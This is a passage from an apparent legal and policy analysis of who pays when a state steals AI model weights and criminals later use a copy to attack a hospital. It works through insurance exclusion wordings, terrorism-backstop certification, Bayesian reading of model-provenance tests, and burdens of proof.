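The 2021 forms define a cyber operation as the use of a computer system on behalf of a state to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information". Copying weights leaves the original files unchanged. The broadest of these clauses, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, therefore seems not to exclude a pure theft of weights, even if the state confesses. An insurer could argue that the thieves manipulated information by editing the server logs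 to hide the theft, but most of the developer's loss wouldn't come from the edited logs.

The 2023 forms close this gap by adding the words "copy" and "remove". Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), an insurer that proved a state had copied the weights could refuse to pay for any resulting loss. The developer should therefore check the date of its policy's exclusion clause as carefully as what the clause excludes.

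LMA5567A and LMA5567B also treat copying as a cyber operation, but in peacetime they exclude the loss only if the theft turns a country into an "impacted state". That requires a major detrimental effect either on the country's functioning, through the disruption of an essential service, or on its security or defence. Copying a model doesn't disrupt a service, so the insurer would have to show harm to security or defence. It might argue that the rival state had gained a model that could find flaws in military software. The developer would answer that the theft had not weakened American defences. Either argument could succeed, and the developer's own past warnings about how dangerous its model was would help the insurer.

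An indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in August 2026 describes similar thefts. It accuses 17 members of an Iranian company, the Mabna Institute, of breaking into 144 American universities and at least 42 companies, in many cases for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They allegedly took more than 31 terabytes of research and other data from the universities. Rosanes thinks cyber policies would probably cover most such victims, because intrusions into companies generally fall short of the threshold in LMA5567. That seems right for research papers taken from many universities, but it's less obvious for the weights of a single model with military uses.

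The developer must first show that it suffered a loss the policy covers. Many cyber policies pay for investigating a breach, repairing systems and defending lawsuits, but not for the commercial value of a stolen secret. Under such a policy, the dispute might be about a few million dollars of costs, while the developer bears the main loss itself.

### The hospital's loss from the later attack

Suppose the attackers who locked the hospital's records were ordinary criminals who had bought access to the stolen model. Their attack wouldn't be a cyber operation under any of the clauses, since no state carried it out or directed it. The insurer could refuse the claim only by tracing the loss to the theft fourteen months earlier. It would have to prove the same links, from the theft to the model's use in the attack, that the injured patient must prove in a suit against the state.

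Even then, the wording causes a problem for the insurer:

| Form | Is the theft a cyber operation? | Required connection with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| LMA5564 (2021) | No | "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through or in consequence of" |
| LMA5564A (2023) | Yes | "arising from" |

The older connecting words are broad enough to cover a crime committed long after the theft, but the older definition doesn't include copying. The newer definition does, but the connecting words used with it are narrower. The 2023 form excludes losses "directly or indirectly" arising from war but omits those words for cyber operations, so a judge could reasonably conclude that a cyber operation must be more closely connected to the loss. The form also excludes only "that part" of a loss which arises from the operation.

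An insurer could reply that American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, and the *Merck* opinion cites cases in which New Jersey courts did so even in exclusions. On that reading, the exclusion might apply simply because the criminals couldn't have attacked without the stolen model. But they chose the victim and the date without the state's help, and a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably decide that the loss arose from their crime. If they could have done the same damage with a freely available model, the insurer's argument would also fail on causation.

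If the state ordered the attack on the hospital, the insurer wouldn't need to prove the theft. Locking the records would be a cyber operation under every version of the exclusion, whichever model the attackers used. LMA5564A would exclude the loss. LMA5567A probably wouldn't in peacetime, because although it lists health services as essential, closing one hospital would hardly stop a country from functioning. The insurer should therefore spend far more on finding out who ordered the attack than on tracing where the model came from.

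### Why insurers fear state attacks

Policyholders have objected strongly to broad exclusions. In *Merck*, New Jersey's hospital association and several industry groups warned the court that the insurers' reading could damage many kinds of cover that businesses rely on. A group of insurance law professors pointed out that insurers could have used clearer wording to exclude cyberattacks. Lloyd's has since required its insurers to use such wording, but clearer wording doesn't help a policyholder who needs money quickly and can't find out who attacked it.

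The insurers' main reply is that state attacks can cause many large losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a given year. The insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $200 million in a year. If instead a single piece of malware has a 1 percent chance each year of hitting all 1,000 companies, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but a year when that happens costs $10 billion and may bankrupt the insurer.

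*State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a bulletin from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, explains that states may design attacks to disrupt other countries, and so to cause failures across whole systems. NotPetya made this more than a theoretical worry. Kennedys cites reports that it cost three American organisations alone more than $1 billion.

The systemic-risk argument justifies excluding another NotPetya better than excluding a theft from one developer. Turk concedes in the bulletin that some state attacks pose no systemic risk and that systemic risk has other causes, and a stolen model could be one of them. If criminals used copies of it to attack hundreds of hospitals in the same month, insurers' losses would be highly correlated even though no state had ordered the attacks. A clause that depends on the size of the damage, like LMA5567, addresses the insurers' concern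 better than one that excludes everything a state does.

Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* (2026) reports that some insurers have begun selling cover for state-backed attacks again, which will test whether anyone can price the risk.

### Exclusions for AI itself

An insurer may not need to prove that a state was involved if the policy excludes harm from AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three such exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. One removes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from a company's general liability cover. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) does the same for cover against liability for products and completed work.

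If the patient sued the hospital for failing to protect its systems, the hospital's liability insurer might rely on the first of these. It would have to prove that a generative AI model helped cause the injury, but not which model, who had stolen it or who was using it. The speed and style of the agent's commands might be enough to prove that. The insurer would still have to persuade the court that the injury arose out of AI and not out of the hospital's poor security.

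Some wordings go even further. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, set out an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising out of any "actual or alleged" use of AI "by any person or entity". An allegation would be enough, so the insurer could refuse to pay because of the patient's own complaint. The clause also excludes claims that the policyholder breached a duty about the "containment" of AI, which sounds very much like a claim that a developer let someone steal its weights. The exclusion applies only to claims that others make against the policyholder, so it wouldn't affect the hospital's claim for the cost of restoring its own computers.

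*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion that applies only to the use of generative AI "by the insured". Criminals who attack a hospital with AI are not the insured, so the hospital would keep its cover. A company buying insurance should try hard to get those three words into any AI exclusion in its policy.

It's unclear how many policies contain any of these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to quickly add some version of the exclusions to most kinds of policy. She also said there was no leading case yet on how courts would read them.

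### Official certification

Several proposals would take decisions about attribution away from insurers and courts. The usual model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the US government shares insurers' losses from an attack once the Treasury Secretary certifies it as terrorism. Certification applies to every insurer, which avoids the opposite conclusions that separate lawsuits over one attack could reach.

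Certification requires officials to make a decision, and the Treasury never announced one on the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. U.S. Congress' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026, would extend the programme to 2034 and set deadlines for certification reviews. The Secretary would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and normally finish within 90 days after that. A decision to certify would be "irrevocable".

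Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes the 30 days as running from the attack, but the bill counts them from the start of the Secretary's review. It sets no date by which a review must start, so a Secretary could still delay a decision by not starting one. The Senate approved its own version of the bill on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers still had to settle their differences over some of the programme's thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

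The existing programme would be poorly suited to stolen weights. Hermann summarises a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that many cyberattacks might not count as violent or dangerous, might not clearly aim to coerce the public or the government, and might not meet the rules on where the damage occurs. A spy agency that secretly copies weights isn't trying to coerce anyone. The office suggested that Congress might need a separate programme with clearer criteria, but the House bill doesn't create one.

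Talesh and Cunningham (2022) drafted a law for such a programme. Participants would have to accept an official certificate of who carried out an attack and agree not to rely on war exclusions. BENS's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) proposes a federal pool for the losses those exclusions leave uncovered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Creating a Federally Sponsored Cyber Insurance Program* proposes covering catastrophic attacks by states, terrorists or criminals, even if nobody could determine who was responsible.

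The last idea is the most useful for victims, because officials can be wrong or have political reasons to accuse someone, and a certificate would make their mistakes harder to correct. It also matches the insurers' argument, which is about the size of the losses, not who caused them. But a catastrophe programme would do little for one developer that had lost its weights or one hospital that had closed for a day. Their claims would still depend on the wording of their own policies.

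## Three cases worked through with numbers

In the hospital case, a scientist might testify that the suspect model matches the stolen one, and that the test wrongly matches only one unrelated model in 1,000. The probability that the suspect is a copy depends on both that error rate and how many other models it could have come from, but many jurors would take the testimony to mean that the probability is 99.9 percent. Jurors also need a way to combine the probabilities for each link. The figures for the hospital case are illustrations, not estimates for a real case.

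### From a match to a probability

Suppose the suspect model could have come from any of 200 models, all equally likely before the test, and the test never misses a copy. Among 200,000 such suspect models, 1,000 would come from the developer's model, and all 1,000 would match it. One in 1,000 of the other 199,000 would match by chance, which adds 199 false matches. So about 83 percent of the matches, or 1,000 of 1,199, would be genuine.

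The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, uses odds:

odds after the test = likelihood ratio × odds before the test

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a match if the developer's model is the source, divided by the chance if it isn't. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000. The odds before the test were 1 to 199, so the odds after it are 1,000 to 199, which is again a probability of 83 percent. Stemma, the test based on shared mistakes, caught 87.8 percent of related pairs with a false-match rate of 1 percent, so its likelihood ratio is about 88.

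| Probability before the test | After a match, ratio of 88 | After a match, ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 31% | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The jurors' 99.9 percent would be right only if they had already thought there was a 50 percent chance that the developer's model was the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls their mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, which means confusing the chance that an innocent suspect would match with the chance that a matching suspect is innocent.

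The two sides don't have to agree on a starting probability. In *State v. Boyd*, a Minnesota paternity case from 1983, a random man had a 1 in 1,121 chance of matching the child's father genetically. By the encyclopedia's calculation, a man who was 1 percent likely to be the father before the test would be about 92 percent likely afterwards, and any starting probability above 0.8 percent would give at least 90 percent. Similarly, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 meets the civil standard if the starting probability is more than about 1 in 1,000.

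The expert can strengthen a match by testing the other possible sources. If 100 of the other 199 models fail to match the suspect, the probability for the developer's model rises from 83 to 91 percent. Running a second test on the same pair and multiplying the two false-match rates would be risky, because models trained on similar data might falsely match on both tests. In the English prosecution of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died, an expert put the chance of one sudden infant death at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million, although genes or surroundings could have made both deaths more likely. An appeal court later reversed Clark's conviction.

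Reading a p-value as the chance of innocence is the same fallacy. The American Statistical Association warns against it, according to Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). A p-value also covers only half of the likelihood ratio, because it is calculated on the assumption that the models are unrelated and doesn't measure how likely the result would be if one were a copy.

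A low p-value can favour the company once the court considers how often a real copy would produce it. When Zhu and colleagues compared models' weights, real copies typically gave p-values far below one in a billion. Suppose a copy would give a value between 0.0005 and 0.001 only once in 10,000 tests. An unrelated model would do so five times in 10,000, so a result in that range would be five times as likely from an unrelated model as from a copy, which favours the company. An expert would have to consider whether heavy retraining of a copy could explain such a weak match, but shouldn't present the match as near-proof of copying.

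### Combining the links

Suppose the patient sues the state and nobody disputes that the attacker used the suspect model. The evidence makes state attribution 80 percent likely, provenance 90 percent and but-for causation 60 percent. Each passes the civil standard. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 43 percent.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described this paradox in 1977. Either courts sometimes uphold a claim that is probably false, or a claimant can prove every element and still lose.

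Jury instructions on this point vary by jurisdiction. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, examined standard civil instructions from 47 American jurisdictions. Only 11 told jurors to find for a plaintiff who had proved each element separately. In the District of Columbia, jurors hear that if the plaintiff does so, "your verdict must be for" the plaintiff, and Illinois has a similar instruction. Eighteen jurisdictions apply the standard both to each element and to the claim as a whole, which would make the patient's case harder to win there than in Illinois.

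Schwartz and Sober think the paradox matters little. They read most instructions as making proof of each element necessary for a verdict but not enough by itself. They also point out that the elements of a claim are rarely independent, so the correct calculation is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A, given B and C) × P(B, given C) × P(C)

This could save the patient's case. Suppose the company's records show that it bought the model from an intelligence service. If the model is a copy, those records might make state attribution 95 percent likely instead of 80. The product would then be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 51 percent. Without evidence connecting the links this way, it would stay at 43 percent.

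Other scholars would let the patient win without it. In *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic*, the law professor Kevin Clermont treats findings as partial truths, so a claim is as strong as its weakest element, here 60 percent. That approach suits questions of degree, such as whether a driver was careless, better than yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state stole a file.

*Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (Pardo and Allen, 2018) defends the best-known alternative, relative plausibility. On this theory, jurors compare the two sides' whole stories and choose the more plausible one, rather than calculating the probability of each element. The state's strongest story would be that it stole the weights and the attacker used a copy, but a free model would have done the same damage. The probability of that story is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 29 percent, so jurors would choose the patient's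 story.

| Method | Result for the patient's claim against the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, assuming independence | 43% | Fails |
| Judge each element separately | 80%, 90% and 60% | Succeeds |
| Take the weakest element | 60% | Succeeds |
| Compare with the best single rival story | 43% against 29% | Succeeds |

*Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (Lazic 2026) argues that comparing stories is compatible with calculating probabilities, because a coherent comparison of two stories amounts to the odds between them. But those odds depend on which stories the jury compares. There is a 57 percent chance that at least one of the patient's links is false, and the state could argue exactly that without choosing which. Lazic's method requires the defence to offer a specific alternative, but American law doesn't. Comparing stories therefore helps the patient mainly by dividing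 the state's defence into several less likely ones.

A patient who sues the developer doesn't have to name the thief, so two links remain, and their product is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. Multiplying them doesn't assume independence, because the 60 percent comes from experiments that already assume the attacker used the copy. Even a judge who multiplied would accept these two links. But the patient must also prove that the developer's security was careless. If that is 90 percent likely, the product falls to 49 percent.

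### Three versions of the hospital case

Now suppose the parties do dispute which model attacked the hospital. The theft is certain from the developer's logs, and there is still an 80 percent chance that the state was responsible for it. The table leaves out carelessness, and each row assumes that the links above it are true.

| Illustrative probability | Weights published | Copy sold as a service | Only traces remain |
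|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect model is a copy | 99% | 90% | No suspect model |
| The copy carried out the attack | 57% | 95% | 32% |
| The harm would not have happened without it | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All the links for a suit against the developer | 34% | 51% | 19% |
| The same links plus state attribution | 27% | 41% | 15% |

A patient suing the state must also show that the state was responsible for the attack, so the last row overstates the patient's case. In an American court, the suit would probably fail on immunity before the judge considered any of this evidence. If the developer's own insurance policy excludes state-backed copying, the insurer has to prove only that the theft happened and that the state was behind it. An 80 percent probability would be enough in all three versions if the court admitted the evidence.

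**Someone publishes the weights online a month before the attack.** An expert can compare them with the developer's sealed copy and show almost conclusively where they came from. The expert can also run the modified copy against a replica of the hospital's network, which should make the causation evidence more reliable.

Use is the hardest element to prove, because anyone could have downloaded the file and run it privately. Suppose 20 models, including the copy, are equally likely to have carried out the attack, and a classifier recognises 75 percent of the copy's texts but wrongly flags 3 percent of other models' texts. Its likelihood ratio is 25, so a match gives odds of 25 to 19 that the copy was used, or a probability of 57 percent. A jury that considered each element separately could still find against the developer.

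The patient would have great trouble proving that the state was responsible for the attack. The hospital's insurer would have the same trouble relying on an exclusion for state-backed attacks. While the model was secret, the insurer could argue that only the thief or its partners could have used it, but it could no longer argue this after the model was published.

**The copy answers questions through a foreign service.** The developer's expert matches the service's answers to the developer's model and rules out half the other candidates, which makes it about 90 percent likely that the service runs a copy of that model. Investigators also find a script on the hospital's server that contains a working access key for the service. The script makes it very likely that the copy was used, but it doesn't identify the customer.

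This is the patient's best case against the developer, even though the evidence of provenance is weaker than with published weights. Causation is now the element closest to failing. If the defence shows that free models would have done a little better than the patient's expert allowed, the probability of causation could fall below 50 percent. The claims that depend on a state's involvement fail because the customer is unknown. The patient can show that the state stole the model but not that it attacked the hospital, and the hospital's insurer has the same problem.

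**Only traces remain.** The patient has only the agent's commands and text. The classifier, trained using only the unmodified sealed copy, recognises 45 percent of the attacking model's texts and wrongly flags 5 percent of others, a likelihood ratio of 9. With the same 20 candidates, the odds that the attacking model came from the stolen weights are 9 to 19, a probability of 32 percent. The claims against the developer and the state both fail on provenance, however the court combines the links.

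The hospital's insurer could still win if the attackers' servers and malware show that a state probably ordered the attack, as long as the policy's exclusion doesn't also require damage on a national scale.

### If the developer kept no records

In all three versions, the developer had logs and a sealed copy. If it had kept no useful logs, no fingerprints and no copy of the stolen version, the patient would have little to compare, and might ask the court to make the developer prove that its model wasn't involved.

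**Adverse inference.** Under federal Rule 37(e), a judge can tell jurors to presume that electronic evidence was unfavorable to a party that destroyed it to keep it from the other side. But the rule doesn't cover records the party never made.

Courts have been more generous to claimants when the defendant had a duty to keep records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that if an employer fails to keep proper records of working hours, workers can rely on a reasonable estimate, which the employer must then disprove. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the English Court of Appeal took a similar approach to a shipping company that had never measured the noise on its ships. The patient would need to find a comparable duty to keep logs or a sealed copy.

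Even with such a duty, the inference could be unfair, because the developer's missing logs would have shown the theft but not what the copy did fourteen months later on someone else's computers. Any inference should cover only what the logs could have proved.

**Res ipsa loquitur** ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer carelessness when something under the defendant's control causes an accident that rarely happens without carelessness. In the classic case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The patient could argue that a well-run company doesn't lose its weights.

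The developer can reasonably answer that a capable intelligence service might steal weights even from a careful company, so it would be unfair to infer carelessness from the theft alone. Even if the court did infer carelessness, the patient would still have to prove provenance, use and but-for causation.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume whichever the claimant shows is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

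The directive would help the patient less than it seems to. A developer wouldn't trigger the disclosure presumption by failing to make logs, because logs that never existed aren't "at the defendant's disposal". A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The developer in the invented case used its model only internally, so it could rely on this defence unless it had used the model commercially in Europe. The foreign company would be easier to hold liable if it had substantially modified the copy and sold access to it in Europe. The hospital couldn't claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons.

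The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, which the centre-right opposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senate negotiators also want AI companies to owe a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a duty might settle whether the developer owed the patient anything, but the patient would still have to show which model attacked the hospital.

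A legislature could go further and presume provenance whenever a developer had lost its weights and kept no records. The objection to this is clearest when only traces remain, because the developer would have to pay despite a 68 percent chance that another model had attacked the hospital. Without a sealed copy, it would have little hope of proving that another model was responsible.

A fairer law would require developers to keep a sealed copy of every frontier model. If a developer didn't, the burden of proof would shift to it, but only on provenance. Developers could easily avoid this presumption, since storing a copy costs very little compared with training a model. The law should make an exception for a developer that kept a copy but lost it through no fault of its own, since it would be just as unable to rebut the presumption as one that never kept a copy.
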